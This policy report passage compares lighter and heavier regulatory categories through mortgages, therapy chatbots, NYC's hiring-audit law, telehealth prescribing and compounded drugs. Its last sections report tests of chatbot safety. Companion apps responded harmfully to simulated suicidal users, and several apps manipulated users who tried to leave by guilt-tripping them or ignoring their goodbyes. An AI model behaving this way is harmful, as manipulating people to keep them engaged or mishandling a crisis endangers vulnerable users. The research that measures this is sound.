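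Some counties had many banks with these problems and others had few, so the researchers could compare the changes in the two groups, which economists call a difference-in-differences test. In an invented example, shadow banks start with 30% of the market in each of two counties. Their share rises to 55% in the county where banks had to raise a lot of capital and to 43% in the other. Online lending reached both counties, so it could explain the 13-point rise they share, but not the additional 12 points in the first county.

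The test assumes that the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the new rules. That could be false if, for instance, the weakest banks were in places where house prices had fallen furthest. Using four burdens helps, because one hidden difference between counties is less likely to produce the same pattern four times. In all four tests, banks cut back where they faced more constraints, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

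To isolate the effect of technology, Buchak and colleagues compared shadow banks with each other, since none of them was under bank regulation. Online, or "fintech," lenders made about a quarter of shadow banks' loans by 2015. They charged interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher than other shadow banks did, or about $450 more a year on a $300,000 loan. Borrowers were apparently paying for convenience. In a 2017 draft of the study, the other shadow banks charged slightly less than traditional banks, as one would expect if they passed on some of their savings from lighter rules.

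### How the study reached 60% and 30%

The county tests can't show how much of the national growth came from regulation. Even the less exposed county in the example had banks that faced some new rules, and the 13 points include the effect of those rules. To estimate the national figure, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, fintech lenders and other shadow banks compete for borrowers. The three types differ in regulatory burden, service quality and lending costs.

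The model uses interest rates and market shares to estimate why shadow banks grew. If a type of lender gains customers while charging more, its service must have become more attractive. If banks lose customers and neither rates nor service quality explains it, the model attributes the loss to regulation. By this estimate, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of the growth and technology for roughly 30%.

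These percentages are less solid than the county results. Anything else that made banks retreat, such as their managers' own caution after the crisis, could be counted in the regulatory share. The split also changed from 55% and 35% in an early 2017 draft to 70% and 30% in a later one. Regulation was the larger cause in every version, and that is probably all one should conclude from the numbers.

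Studies of other loans also found that regulation had an effect. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019), a lecture by a coauthor of the mortgage study, describes work by Tang on an accounting change that made banks tighten their personal lending. Applications to the online lender LendingClub rose by 25% in the counties where the change affected banks most. Irani and colleagues found that nonbanks took on corporate loans with higher capital requirements when banks were short of capital.

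### Where shadow banks did not take over

Shadow banks gained market share mainly in loans that a lender can easily sell. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages up to a size limit. Lenders usually have to keep and finance larger mortgages, called "jumbo" loans, themselves. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that shadow banks gained about 30 percentage points of market share in loans within the limit between 2008 and 2017, while traditional banks kept around 80% of the jumbo market.

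The banks' share jumps by 30 points at the size limit. This suggests that shadow banks, which have no deposits, lacked the money to hold large loans, because a preference for banks among wealthy borrowers would make the share rise gradually with loan size. So a lighter category attracts only the business that companies in it can do. This would not hold back the maker of a stress chatbot much, because a wellness app can run on the same model as a medical device. It would matter if the maker needed to sell to insurers that pay only for authorized treatments.

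Public support also helped shadow banks grow. Fintech lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy their loans, according to Chicago Booth Review's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* (2017). Shadow banks did even better in loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves people with weaker credit. Their share of these loans rose from 45% to 75% between 2007 and 2015. If the government had not been willing to buy or insure the loans, the same bank rules might have led to far less arbitrage and left more people without a mortgage.

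Government buyers and insurers also set standards for the loans they accept, so borrowing from a shadow bank did not avoid regulation entirely. The study focuses more on who made the loans than on whether borrowers were worse protected. The 2017 draft found that shadow banks' loans were more likely to end in default than bank loans with similar recorded characteristics.

The later paper also found that constraints such as the risk of lawsuits and enforcement did more than higher capital requirements to move lending to shadow banks. Banks were easier targets for lawsuits and enforcement than their new competitors. If plaintiffs mostly sue large AI companies, liability could likewise move users to small ones with less to lose. This complicates the view that liability determines a product's safeguards regardless of its category.

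Banks could also adapt without giving up customers. In a simulation in the same paper, raising capital requirements to 9% cut the lending that banks kept on their own books by 88% but cut their total lending by only 25%, because they sold more loans instead. Mortgage lending as a whole fell by 10%. Counting only the companies that leave a market would miss most of this response.

Nonbanks now make most American mortgages, though estimates of their share vary. Independent mortgage banks made 57.8% of all home loans in 2025, up from 55.8% in 2024, according to Citizen Tribune's *iEmergent releases 2025 HMDA insights*. Ivey (2025), in *Large Lenders, Nonbanks Increase Market Share in 1Q*, put the share for all nonbanks at 66.4% in early 2025. Tomo's *Nonbank Lenders Originate Two-Thirds of All U.S. Mortgages. Here's Why* reports that the nonbank share of home-purchase loans fell from 66.1% in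 2024 to 64.2% in 2025, the first decline since 2016. The nonbank share of FHA loans has reached 90%, according to a trade association's count in HousingWire.

The 60% and 30% figures do not apply to the growth since 2015. American Banker's *Largest lenders generate 20% of total mortgage volume* describes a market in which lenders lead largely because of their size and efficient technology. Shadow banks may have grown at first because of the rules and then kept growing because they had become good at making mortgages.

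### Woebot and the arrival of language models

In the mortgage case, rules for banks became much tougher after 2008, whereas the FDA's wellness policy had been in place for years when ChatGPT appeared. A constant difference in rules between categories can't by itself explain the sudden growth of AI chatbots. It can still determine which category new demand ends up in, if companies anticipate the demand and pick the category in which they can serve it soonest.

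The therapy chatbot Woebot is the most often cited evidence that rules drive products out. It began in 2017 on Facebook Messenger, and its maker raised $123 million, according to Refractor's *Therapy shock*. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the app's closure on the cost of FDA authorization. She also told Aguilar that the agency had given no guidance on how to test products built on large language models. FDA advisers discussed such products in November 2025, four months after the app closed.

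But the app that closed was not a regulated device. Woebot Health's *Payer Woebot for Adults Informational Booklet* (2024) offered it to health plans on a monthly subscription and stated that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved it. Woebot was already in a lighter category, and the company could have kept selling it there. Either the attempt to move it into the heavier category failed, or the company was no longer willing to pay for that attempt.

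Woebot had already lost most of its audience because of the attempt. In an interview before the closure, Schweizer Monat's *People are more willing to disclose to an AI*, Darcy said that 1.5 million people had used the app while it was free on the App Store. The company then withdrew the free version because it was working with US regulators, and began selling through healthcare providers. Darcy said, "We have to hope that this is a business model that works out." The rules may therefore have hurt Woebot by changing whom it sold to, as well as by adding the cost of trials and paperwork.

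Technology is also a good explanation for Woebot's closure. Woebot followed scripts, and from late 2022 anyone could have a much freer conversation with ChatGPT. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) attributes the closure partly to the FDA's uncertainty and partly to competition from language-model tools whose makers did not seek approval. It adds that most companies that had earlier sought approval for mental health tools without AI, such as video games for people with ADHD, went bankrupt during the process or shortly after it. Those that failed afterwards had already got through the approval process, so they may have failed because too few people were willing to pay for their products.

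Darcy's account doesn't exclude this explanation. Darcy may well be right, but a founder has reason to blame a regulator rather than a product that customers no longer preferred. Wysa, another chatbot that began with scripts, now combines them with generative AI, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. An older product could therefore survive the new technology by adopting it.

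The two causes may be inseparable in Woebot's case. If the company needed a language model to keep its users but could not tell what the FDA would require of one, then the technology made the rules a bigger obstacle. Woebot might have survived if the FDA had given clear guidance in 2023, or if ChatGPT had not existed.

Technological limits can also drive a product off the market. Yara AI's founder closed the therapy platform as too dangerous. The company found that its chatbot struggled to follow changes in a user over time and so could not tell whether it was the right level of help, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). The company also worried about liability, but a clearer or cheaper legal category would not have made the chatbot better at following those changes.

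### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment investigators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

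The law covers a tool only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). In practice, the tool must play the predominant part in the decision. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers can properly say they are not covered as long as human managers play that part. An employer can therefore keep its software, have a manager approve the ranking and owe the applicant no audit. Employers also judge for themselves whether the manager or the tool played the predominant part.

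Few employers have published audits. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from five companies in the law's first months, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits after half a year. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though nearly all of them use hiring software.

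Most of the missing audits could be the result of arbitrage, but there are at least three other explanations. Some employers may be breaking the law. Some may use software that only stores applications, or may always have left the decision to a manager. Others stopped using the tools altogether, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found. The law doesn't require a company to explain why it has published nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is violating the law or isn't covered by it. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this problem.

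The published audits have a related weakness. Nearly all the ratios the students found were above 0.8, which may mean that the tools are fair or that employers whose tools scored badly decided the law did not cover them.

A state audit in December 2025 suggests that outright violations of New York City's Local Law 144 are common. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". A summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. An employer that expects no inspection gains little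 from careful arbitrage, because ignoring the law is no riskier.

Local Law 144 is nevertheless better evidence than Woebot that rules affect conduct, because some employers stopped using their tools when it took effect. The evidence doesn't show how many employers changed the manager's role to escape the law. Employers also have other reasons to keep a person in charge, such as distrust of the software or fear of discrimination suits. None of the counts compares employers in the city with similar employers elsewhere, so these reasons can't be ruled out.

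### A study that could separate the causes

Local Law 144 applies only in New York City, so researchers could use it to make a comparison like the one between counties. Many large employers hire in both the city and New Jersey and use the same software for both. Researchers would need the software vendors' records showing whether, for each vacancy, the tool rejected applicants by itself, ranked them for a manager or was switched off. The records would have to begin before the city council passed the law in November 2021, because employers then had more than a year and a half to prepare.

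Let Y be the share of vacancies in which the tool decides by itself, at location j in month t. The researchers would estimate:

Y_jt = a_j + b_t + β (C_j × L_t) + e_jt

The term a_j captures lasting differences between locations, and b_t captures whatever changed everywhere in a given month, such as the release of a better model. C is 1 for locations in the city and 0 elsewhere, L is 1 once the law applies and 0 before, and e is the remaining error. The coefficient β is the extra change in the city once the law applies. Technology and demand can explain that change only if they changed differently in the city than elsewhere.

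Suppose that before the law, the tool decides by itself in 40% of vacancies, both in the city and elsewhere. Afterwards it does so in 22% of vacancies in the city and 34% elsewhere, so β is −12 points. The 6-point fall elsewhere would have come from technology, fashion or the job market. Suppose also that employers switched the tool off in vacancies that account for 4 of the 12 points, and that a manager now makes the final decision in those that account for the other 8.

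Those 8 points could be arbitrage or a real improvement for applicants. The researchers could find out which by checking how often managers depart from the tool's advice. If managers accept 99% of its rejections, applicants get almost the same decisions as before, without the audit. If managers overturn one in five, the human reviewer is a safeguard, and the law has done some good even though the employer published nothing.

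To measure the effect of technology, the researchers could copy the comparison between fintech lenders and other shadow banks. Outside the city, where the audit rule doesn't apply, they could check whether employers that bought generative AI tools leave more or fewer decisions to managers than employers with older résumé scanners. Any difference would come from the tools or from the kind of employer that buys them, so the researchers would want to follow the same employers as they switched to generative AI.

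An employer might also adopt one setting everywhere for simplicity, as companies do under the Brussels effect. The New Jersey figures would then include part of the law's influence, and β would be too small. Stricter enforcement offers a second test. The city department has more money and staff and has become more aggressive under a new commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). If inspections led employers to publish audits without changing how they use their tools, those employers had probably been covered by the law all along and had been evading it.

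A similar study of therapy chatbots would be harder. Researchers could compare what people use in Illinois, the first state to ban AI therapy, with what they use in neighboring states, but the maker of an app normally writes one description for the whole country. If the ban led it to replace "therapy" with "wellness" everywhere, people in neighboring states would see the same change, and the comparison would miss it. It might work better to check whether apps that had promised therapy before the ban changed their claims more than apps that had promised only relaxation.

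Researchers would also have to allow for causes that strengthen each other, as may have happened with Woebot. Suppose that lightly regulated chatbots would gain 10 points of market share from lighter rules alone, 20 points from language models alone and 50 points from both together. The remaining 20 points come from the combination, and researchers who reported only a percentage for each cause would have to allocate those points to one or both. A government deciding whether to close the lighter category would instead need to know that closing it would prevent 30 of the 50 points, since language models alone would still bring the other 20.

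## What happened to safeguards when telehealth rules were relaxed

In March 2020 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspended nationwide a safeguard that had generally required clinicians to examine patients in person before prescribing them controlled drugs over the internet. The law restricts these drugs, which include Adderall, Xanax and many painkillers, because people may abuse them or become dependent on them. The suspension let companies treat distant patients without opening clinics. The founder of one company that did so went to prison for illegally distributing drugs. But under the same relaxed rules, people treated for opioid addiction by video did at least as well as those treated in a clinic.

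### The in-person rule and its suspension

The rule comes from the Ryan Haight Act of 2008. According to DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), Haight was an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. A doctor who had never examined him prescribed it, and an online pharmacy supplied it. The Act requires only one in-person evaluation and doesn't set a schedule for later visits.

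Congress allowed some exceptions for telemedicine, including one for public health emergencies and one for clinicians with a special DEA registration. The DEA had never created that registration, so it used the emergency exception during the pandemic. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Ruthia He* (2024), the indictment in the first case below, lists the conditions of the emergency exception. The prescription still had to have a legitimate medical purpose and come from a practitioner acting in the usual course of practice. Clinician and patient had to communicate live by video. All other federal and state laws still applied.

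The government extended these terms four times, most recently through December 31, 2026. On December 2, 2026, the DEA published a permanent replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Clinicians will need a special registration to prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never examined in person. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) explains that only seven specialties, including psychiatry, can qualify to prescribe the most tightly restricted medicines, such as Adderall and other stimulants. The pandemic terms will in effect continue until August 15, 2027, and clinicians who apply by then can continue while they wait for a decision.

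Letting the exception lapse would have hurt some patients. A Las Vegas psychiatrist said one of his patients in rural Nevada might have had to drive six hours to continue treatment (Backus, 2026, *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*).

### How Done Global removed the medical checks

Done Global, a San Francisco company that launched around the start of the pandemic, offered online diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and prescriptions for stimulants. Members paid $79 a month, according to *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six Years In Prison* (Maxwell, 2026). A member who stayed for a year therefore paid $948, while a person who learned at the first visit that they did not have ADHD had no reason to subscribe.

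Done spent more than $40 million on social media advertising. IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), the government's summary of the case, says the advertisements led people who had other conditions, or who were merely inattentive after months of working from home, to think they had ADHD. Done capped first visits at about half the length of a typical examination, pressed clinicians to diagnose ADHD in that time, and fired or refused to hire those who would not comply.

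Follow-up visits can correct a hurried diagnosis, but Done's pay system discouraged them. After the first consultation, the company paid clinicians only for the number of patients they prescribed to each month, and nothing for follow-up appointments or time spent on care. Ruthia He, the founder and chief executive, wrote that the company wanted to "use the comp structure to dis-encourage follow-up", according to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company arrested* (2024).

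An invented example shows how strong this incentive can be. A clinician has 1,000 patients and receives $20 a month for each one who gets a prescription. Signing each refill in 30 seconds takes a little over eight hours in total and earns $20,000, or $2,400 an hour. Spending ten minutes on each patient earns the same amount but takes 167 hours, which lowers the rate to $120 an hour. If the clinician then decides that 100 patients should stop taking the drug, the month's pay falls by $2,000.

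Software made fast prescribing possible. A member could choose "auto-refill", which sent the prescriber an automatic monthly request that only needed a signature. Some clinicians earned up to $60,000 a month signing a prescription every 30 seconds. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and refills continued during involuntary psychiatric stays and after patients had died. David Brody, the clinical president, personally prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 members without evaluating them or opening their records. That averages about 60 pills each, so he probably signed for most of them only once or twice.

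Pharmacists and insurers provide a second set of checks, because a pharmacist must not knowingly fill an illegitimate prescription and an insurer can demand evidence before paying. Done falsely told insurers that it used standard diagnostic criteria and urine tests and that patients had already tried other drugs, and insurers paid about $12.3 million. By 2023, some pharmacies had stopped filling prescriptions from Done's clinicians. According to the Justice Department's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*, Done then set up a second medical practice to get around those pharmacies' refusals.

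In November 2025, a jury convicted both executives of distributing controlled substances and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. On July 7, 2026, the court sentenced Ruthia He to 72 months in prison and Brody to 24 months, and fined each $1 million. The government said the scheme involved more than 37 million Adderall pills. In its earlier charges, it had cited more than 40 million pills, including other stimulants.

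When prosecutors first brought charges, Done said that it disagreed with them and that they mainly concerned events between February 2020 and January 2023, according to *Digital health company stands by leaders accused of fraud* in Becker's Hospital Review. After the verdict, Brody's lawyer told Reuters reporter Stempel that Brody had worked to expand access to ADHD treatment, had not meant to break the law and had become "a scapegoat". At sentencing, Brody told the judge that he had chosen poorly and owed patients and staff an apology.

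### What was lawful and what was a crime

Ropes & Gray's *DOJ's Done Global Telehealth Prosecution Signals Expanded Criminal Risk* (2026) points out that prosecutors did not argue that prescribing by video or the pandemic exception was illegal. A Done clinician who properly assessed a patient by video, found ADHD and prescribed Adderall was following the rules, and some of its clinicians presumably did this. Monthly fees for medical care and refill requests from software are also legal.

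The crime was prescribing without a legitimate medical purpose, which was just as illegal before 2020. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Riley Alan Levy* (2024), which charged Done's head of operations, adds that some prescriptions followed a short audio call or no conversation at all, so they did not meet even the exception's requirement of live video. Lying to insurers and deleting records would have been crimes under any telehealth policy.

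Done legally entered the market through a lighter category, then broke the duties that still applied there, which this report calls evasion. Brody seems to have considered it closer to avoision, since he described the company's practices as "on the edge" of the law. The verdict is a warning for companies that hope to stay on that edge. Arnall Golden Gregory's *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking* explains that prosecutors used lawful features of the business, such as the subscriptions and the refill software, as evidence that executives intended the unlawful prescriptions.

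The suspended in-person rule protected people mainly by limiting how many patients a careless company could take on. It would have made Done's growth much slower, because the company would have needed somewhere to examine tens of thousands of people. But it would have done little about the refills, since a patient who had seen a clinician once could have gone years without another visit and still satisfied the Ryan Haight Act. In-person visits also didn't stop Florida's "pill mills" from selling opioids in the 2000s.

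Enforcement was slow by comparison. The executives were arrested in June 2024, more than four years after the exception began, and prosecutors allege that the company continued to break the law until February 2025. Closing such a company also harms patients. Many of them did have ADHD, and on the day of the arrests the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that up to 50,000 patients might lose access to their medication and that some could turn to dangerous street drugs.

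### Compounded weight-loss drugs

Weight-loss injections such as Wegovy and Zepbound are not controlled drugs, so the Ryan Haight Act never applied to them. The gap in safeguards came from a different exemption, for compounded drugs, which pharmacies make themselves, normally for patients whom the approved version does not suit. Pharmacies can sell these drugs without anyone first showing the FDA that they are safe and effective. They may not routinely copy a drug that is on the market, but that restriction eases when the approved drug is in shortage, as these injections were from 2022.

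Telehealth companies sold compounded versions of Zepbound and Wegovy for much less than the brand-name price. The FDA declared the shortage of Zepbound's active ingredient over in December 2024 and that of Wegovy's in February 2025, and the broad permission to copy them ended a few months later. Many companies continued, often by offering "personalized" versions with an unusual dose or an added vitamin. The law allows a pharmacy to change a drug if the change makes a significant difference to a particular patient, so adding the same vitamin to everyone's injection is a good candidate for avoision.

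These companies also had fewer obligations when advertising. US law requires the manufacturer, packer or distributor of a prescription drug to include its side effects in advertisements. A telehealth company that finds the customer, arranges the prescription and has a pharmacy ship the drug can argue that it is none of the three. Hims & Hers, one of the largest of these companies, advertised its weight-loss injections during the 2025 Super Bowl. Two senators complained to the FDA that the advertisement left out the side effects and safety information that a drug manufacturer would have had to give.

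That gap in disclosure requirements never allowed companies to mislead people. A separate provision makes a compounded drug illegal to sell if its advertising is false or misleading, whoever makes the claim. In September 2025 the FDA began using this provision on a large scale, sending dozens of warning letters to sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs. Hims & Hers, which received one, replied that it already stated on its website and in customer materials that the FDA had not approved or evaluated these treatments.

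On March 3, 2026, the FDA sent 30 more warning letters to telehealth companies. Foley & Lardner's *GLP‑1 Compliance* describes the agency's objections. Some companies put their own brand on the label as if they had made the drug. Others advertised "Generic Zepbound", although no such generic existed, or called a compounded product an "FDA-approved treatment". A warning letter carries no fine, but the FDA can then seize products or ask a court for an injunction.

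Medvi, the case most relevant to AI, used AI for its marketing and left the prescribing to partner companies. It had $401 million in sales in 2025, and the FDA sent it a warning in February 2026. At the 2025 rate, each month before the warning brought in roughly $33 million in sales.

The partners' clinicians had duties to patients and the pharmacies had duties over the drug, while Medvi, which attracted the customers, had the fewest duties. AI made advertising, the least regulated part of the business, cheaper and faster. Even without replacing a doctor, it could affect how many people received a drug that the FDA had never reviewed.

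There is much less evidence about what happened to patients here than in Done's case. The FDA's letters are about claims made to customers and don't establish that clinicians skipped medical checks. The agency warned in 2024 that some people had injected five to 20 times the intended dose of compounded semaglutide, Wegovy's active ingredient, often because they had to measure it from a vial themselves. By mid-2025 it had received more than 1,000 reports of adverse events linked to compounded weight-loss drugs. It can't calculate a rate from these reports, partly because the lighter federal rules for compounded drugs don't require most compounding pharmacies to report such events.

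### Opioid treatment under the same exception

The exception that let Done prescribe Adderall also let clinicians start patients on buprenorphine without an in-person visit. Buprenorphine is a controlled opioid that relieves craving and withdrawal, and people who stop taking it are at much higher risk of a fatal overdose. For this drug, the government even accepted phone calls without video, and DEA (2026) confirms that the new rule will keep that option.

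In a 2022 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Jones and colleagues compared about 105,000 people with opioid addiction from before the pandemic with about 70,500 during it. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled Americans. The share who received telehealth for their addiction rose from 0.6% to 19.6%. After adjustment for differences such as age and other illnesses, telehealth users in the pandemic group had 27% higher odds of staying on medication. If half of the other patients stayed on it, about 56% of telehealth users would have. Telehealth users also had 33% lower adjusted odds of an overdose that needed medical treatment. A 2023 follow-up found that they had 33% lower odds of dying of an overdose.

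These figures probably overstate the benefit of telehealth. People with a phone, a private room and a fairly stable life find video appointments easier to use, and they may be less likely to overdose anyway. Someone who dropped out of treatment or died early in the year also had less time to use telehealth. The study included all kinds of telehealth for addiction, even counseling for people who had met their clinician in person years before, so it did not directly test the effect of suspending the in-person rule.

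A 2023 study by Hammerslag and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* compared Medicaid patients who started buprenorphine by telehealth with those who started in other ways. In Kentucky, 48% of the telehealth group were still in treatment after 90 days, compared with 44% of the others. In Ohio the figures were 32% and 28%. Patients who started by telehealth were no more likely to have a nonfatal overdose. The four-point difference in retention is modest, and it could reflect who chose telehealth.

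Hailu and colleagues reduced that problem by grouping patients according to their clinicians' use of telehealth instead of their own. A patient whose clinician switched to telehealth had not necessarily chosen it, so differences between patients mattered less. Among about 11,800 privately insured and Medicare Advantage patients, the researchers found no meaningful difference in medication or overdoses between those whose clinicians had moved heavily to telehealth during the pandemic and those whose clinicians had hardly used it.

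The studies suggest that telehealth did not make opioid treatment less safe and may have made it somewhat better. The finding of no difference also supports the case for access, because if care by video is about as good, people who live hours from a clinic lose little by using it. But the studies only include people who were already in treatment or insured, so they can't show how many others would have had no treatment without telehealth. If the access argument is right, those people would benefit most.

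### Pay, product or oversight

Done's clinicians and the clinicians who prescribed buprenorphine worked under the same federal exception, so the exception alone can't explain why their results were so different. Part of the reason is the difference between the drugs. A person with opioid addiction usually benefits from staying on buprenorphine, so a company that wants to keep its subscribers shares some of its patients' interests. But a person without ADHD gains nothing medically from a year of Adderall. Done might have looked like an excellent clinic if it had been judged by retention, the measure used in the opioid studies.

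Pay seems to matter more. The opioid researchers identified telehealth from insurance claims, so they mostly studied clinicians who billed for visits. Done's monthly refills involved no visit and would not have been counted as telehealth in such data. Cerebral, another telehealth company that prescribed stimulants, admitted in a 2024 agreement with prosecutors that it had used prescription targets and financial incentives to increase prescribing. Subscriptions alone don't explain the problem, because companies such as Ophelia and Bicycle Health have also charged monthly fees for buprenorphine treatment. Done charged a monthly fee too, but it paid clinicians nothing for checking on a patient, and they lost money if they stopped a prescription.

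Better oversight could have limited the damage even with the same drug and the same pay. The pharmacies that blocked Done's prescriptions did so at least several months before any arrest, but each pharmacist saw only individual prescriptions, and only people inside the company could see the pay system. In January 2025, the DEA proposed requiring telehealth platforms to register with it, which would have given it direct authority over companies like Done, but it dropped the requirement from the final rule. It also dropped a proposal that no more than half of a clinician's prescriptions for the most restricted drugs could come through telehealth. That limit would have ruled out businesses like Done's, but it would also have prevented honest psychiatrists who work only online from prescribing those drugs.

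The final rule instead requires clinicians to check state databases of controlled prescriptions before prescribing. This can reveal a patient who is collecting pills from several doctors, but a patient with one careless doctor would look normal. Pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions in 2028, and prescribers in 2032. These requirements don't stop a company from paying by the prescription, though doing so can lead to prison, as it did for Done's executives.

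Because the three cases differ in drug, pay and oversight, it's unclear how much each contributed. To hold the drug constant, researchers could compare telehealth companies that prescribe stimulants and pay clinicians for visits with those that prescribe stimulants and pay for prescriptions. They could count how many patients each company turns down at the first appointment and how many it later takes off the drug. If the numbers were similar for both groups, the drug itself or the lack of an in-person visit would be a better explanation than pay.

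## Do AI products in lighter categories behave worse?

Chatbots are easier to compare than telehealth companies, because researchers can send the same messages to many products and rate the answers. Since 2025 they have done this with companion apps, general assistants and wellness apps, and found very large differences among them. But the tests include no product from the heavier category, because the FDA has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care.

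### Companion apps and general assistants in a crisis

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companion apps and 10 general assistants. They left out chatbots developed for mental health. One researcher posed as a teenager with each chatbot in three scenarios, about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was which.

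The pediatricians considered 83% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, but only 22% of the companion apps'. General assistants directed the teenager to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, while companion apps did so in 11%. Even on empathy, which is much of what companion apps sell, 42% of their responses got the top rating, compared with 93% for general assistants. The study ran only one conversation per scenario, so it provides little evidence about any single chatbot.

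*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of newer products, run between May and July 2026. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator. They had a language model play six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. The model held 960 conversations with the chatbots, each 20 turns long. Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked every chatbot reply for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as minimizing the danger or confirming the user's harmful beliefs.

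Companion apps averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behavior per conversation and general assistants 5.0. The averages hide how much the general assistants differ from each other:

| Product | Type | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | Companion | 85.0% |
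| Grok 4.3 | General assistant | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General assistant | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General assistant | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General assistant | 10.0% |

Grok did about as badly as the companion apps, although it is the same type of product as Claude and subject to much the same legal duties. It usually noticed the crisis, fully recognizing the risk in 85% of conversations, but responded harmfully anyway. Grok also came last in a test of advice on breathing problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Grok 4.1 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 22% of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8% for ChatGPT-5.5. Companies that make the same type of product evidently make very different choices about safety.

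The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, so comparing them isolates the effect of the label. The "Therapist" was no safer than the "Bully Cheerleader", though a user might expect it to be. The differences among the three are small enough to be due to chance.

In Liao and colleagues' figures, the harm from companion apps grew with the danger to the user, although they call it "crisis-agnostic". Replika averaged 6 harmful instances per conversation when the user was thinking about suicide and 18 when the user was planning it, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. This may be partly because companion apps tend to go along with the user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) covers 1,674 simulated exchanges with Replika in 25 high-risk scenarios and reports that the app's supportive or mirroring replies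 could reinforce harmful behavior.

The exact numbers in the Singapore test depend on GPT-5.4, which rated the conversations and comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the safest products in the results. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior, but they did not check GPT-5.4's ratings. Only four of them agreed with the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behavior that increased most in companion apps when users began planning. The researchers revised their definitions after this feedback. A biased judge could easily change the order of two similar products, but it probably could not create the gap between 10% and 85%.

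### What happens when a user says goodbye

Many companion apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they earn more when people keep talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested whether this affects what the apps say. They had GPT-4o chat briefly with six apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers checked each reply for manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret or ignoring the goodbye.

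PolyBuzz manipulated the user in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did. Its owner, a public benefit corporation, describes it as a wellness app, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. The FDA had authorized none of the six, so device rules can't explain the difference. The companies' aims and sources of income are a better explanation, though one wellness app is not enough to separate the effects of the two.

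The tactics keep people chatting after they try to leave. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They sent an average of 3.6 more messages if the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, compared with 0.23 if it simply wished them a peaceful day. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment was a reason.

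This supports the first view's claim that products with weaker safeguards can grow faster, at least if growth is measured by time spent. But in another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. A company that measures only conversation length would see the gain immediately and might never connect the tactics with the users who left later.

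### Safeguards that changed without a change of category

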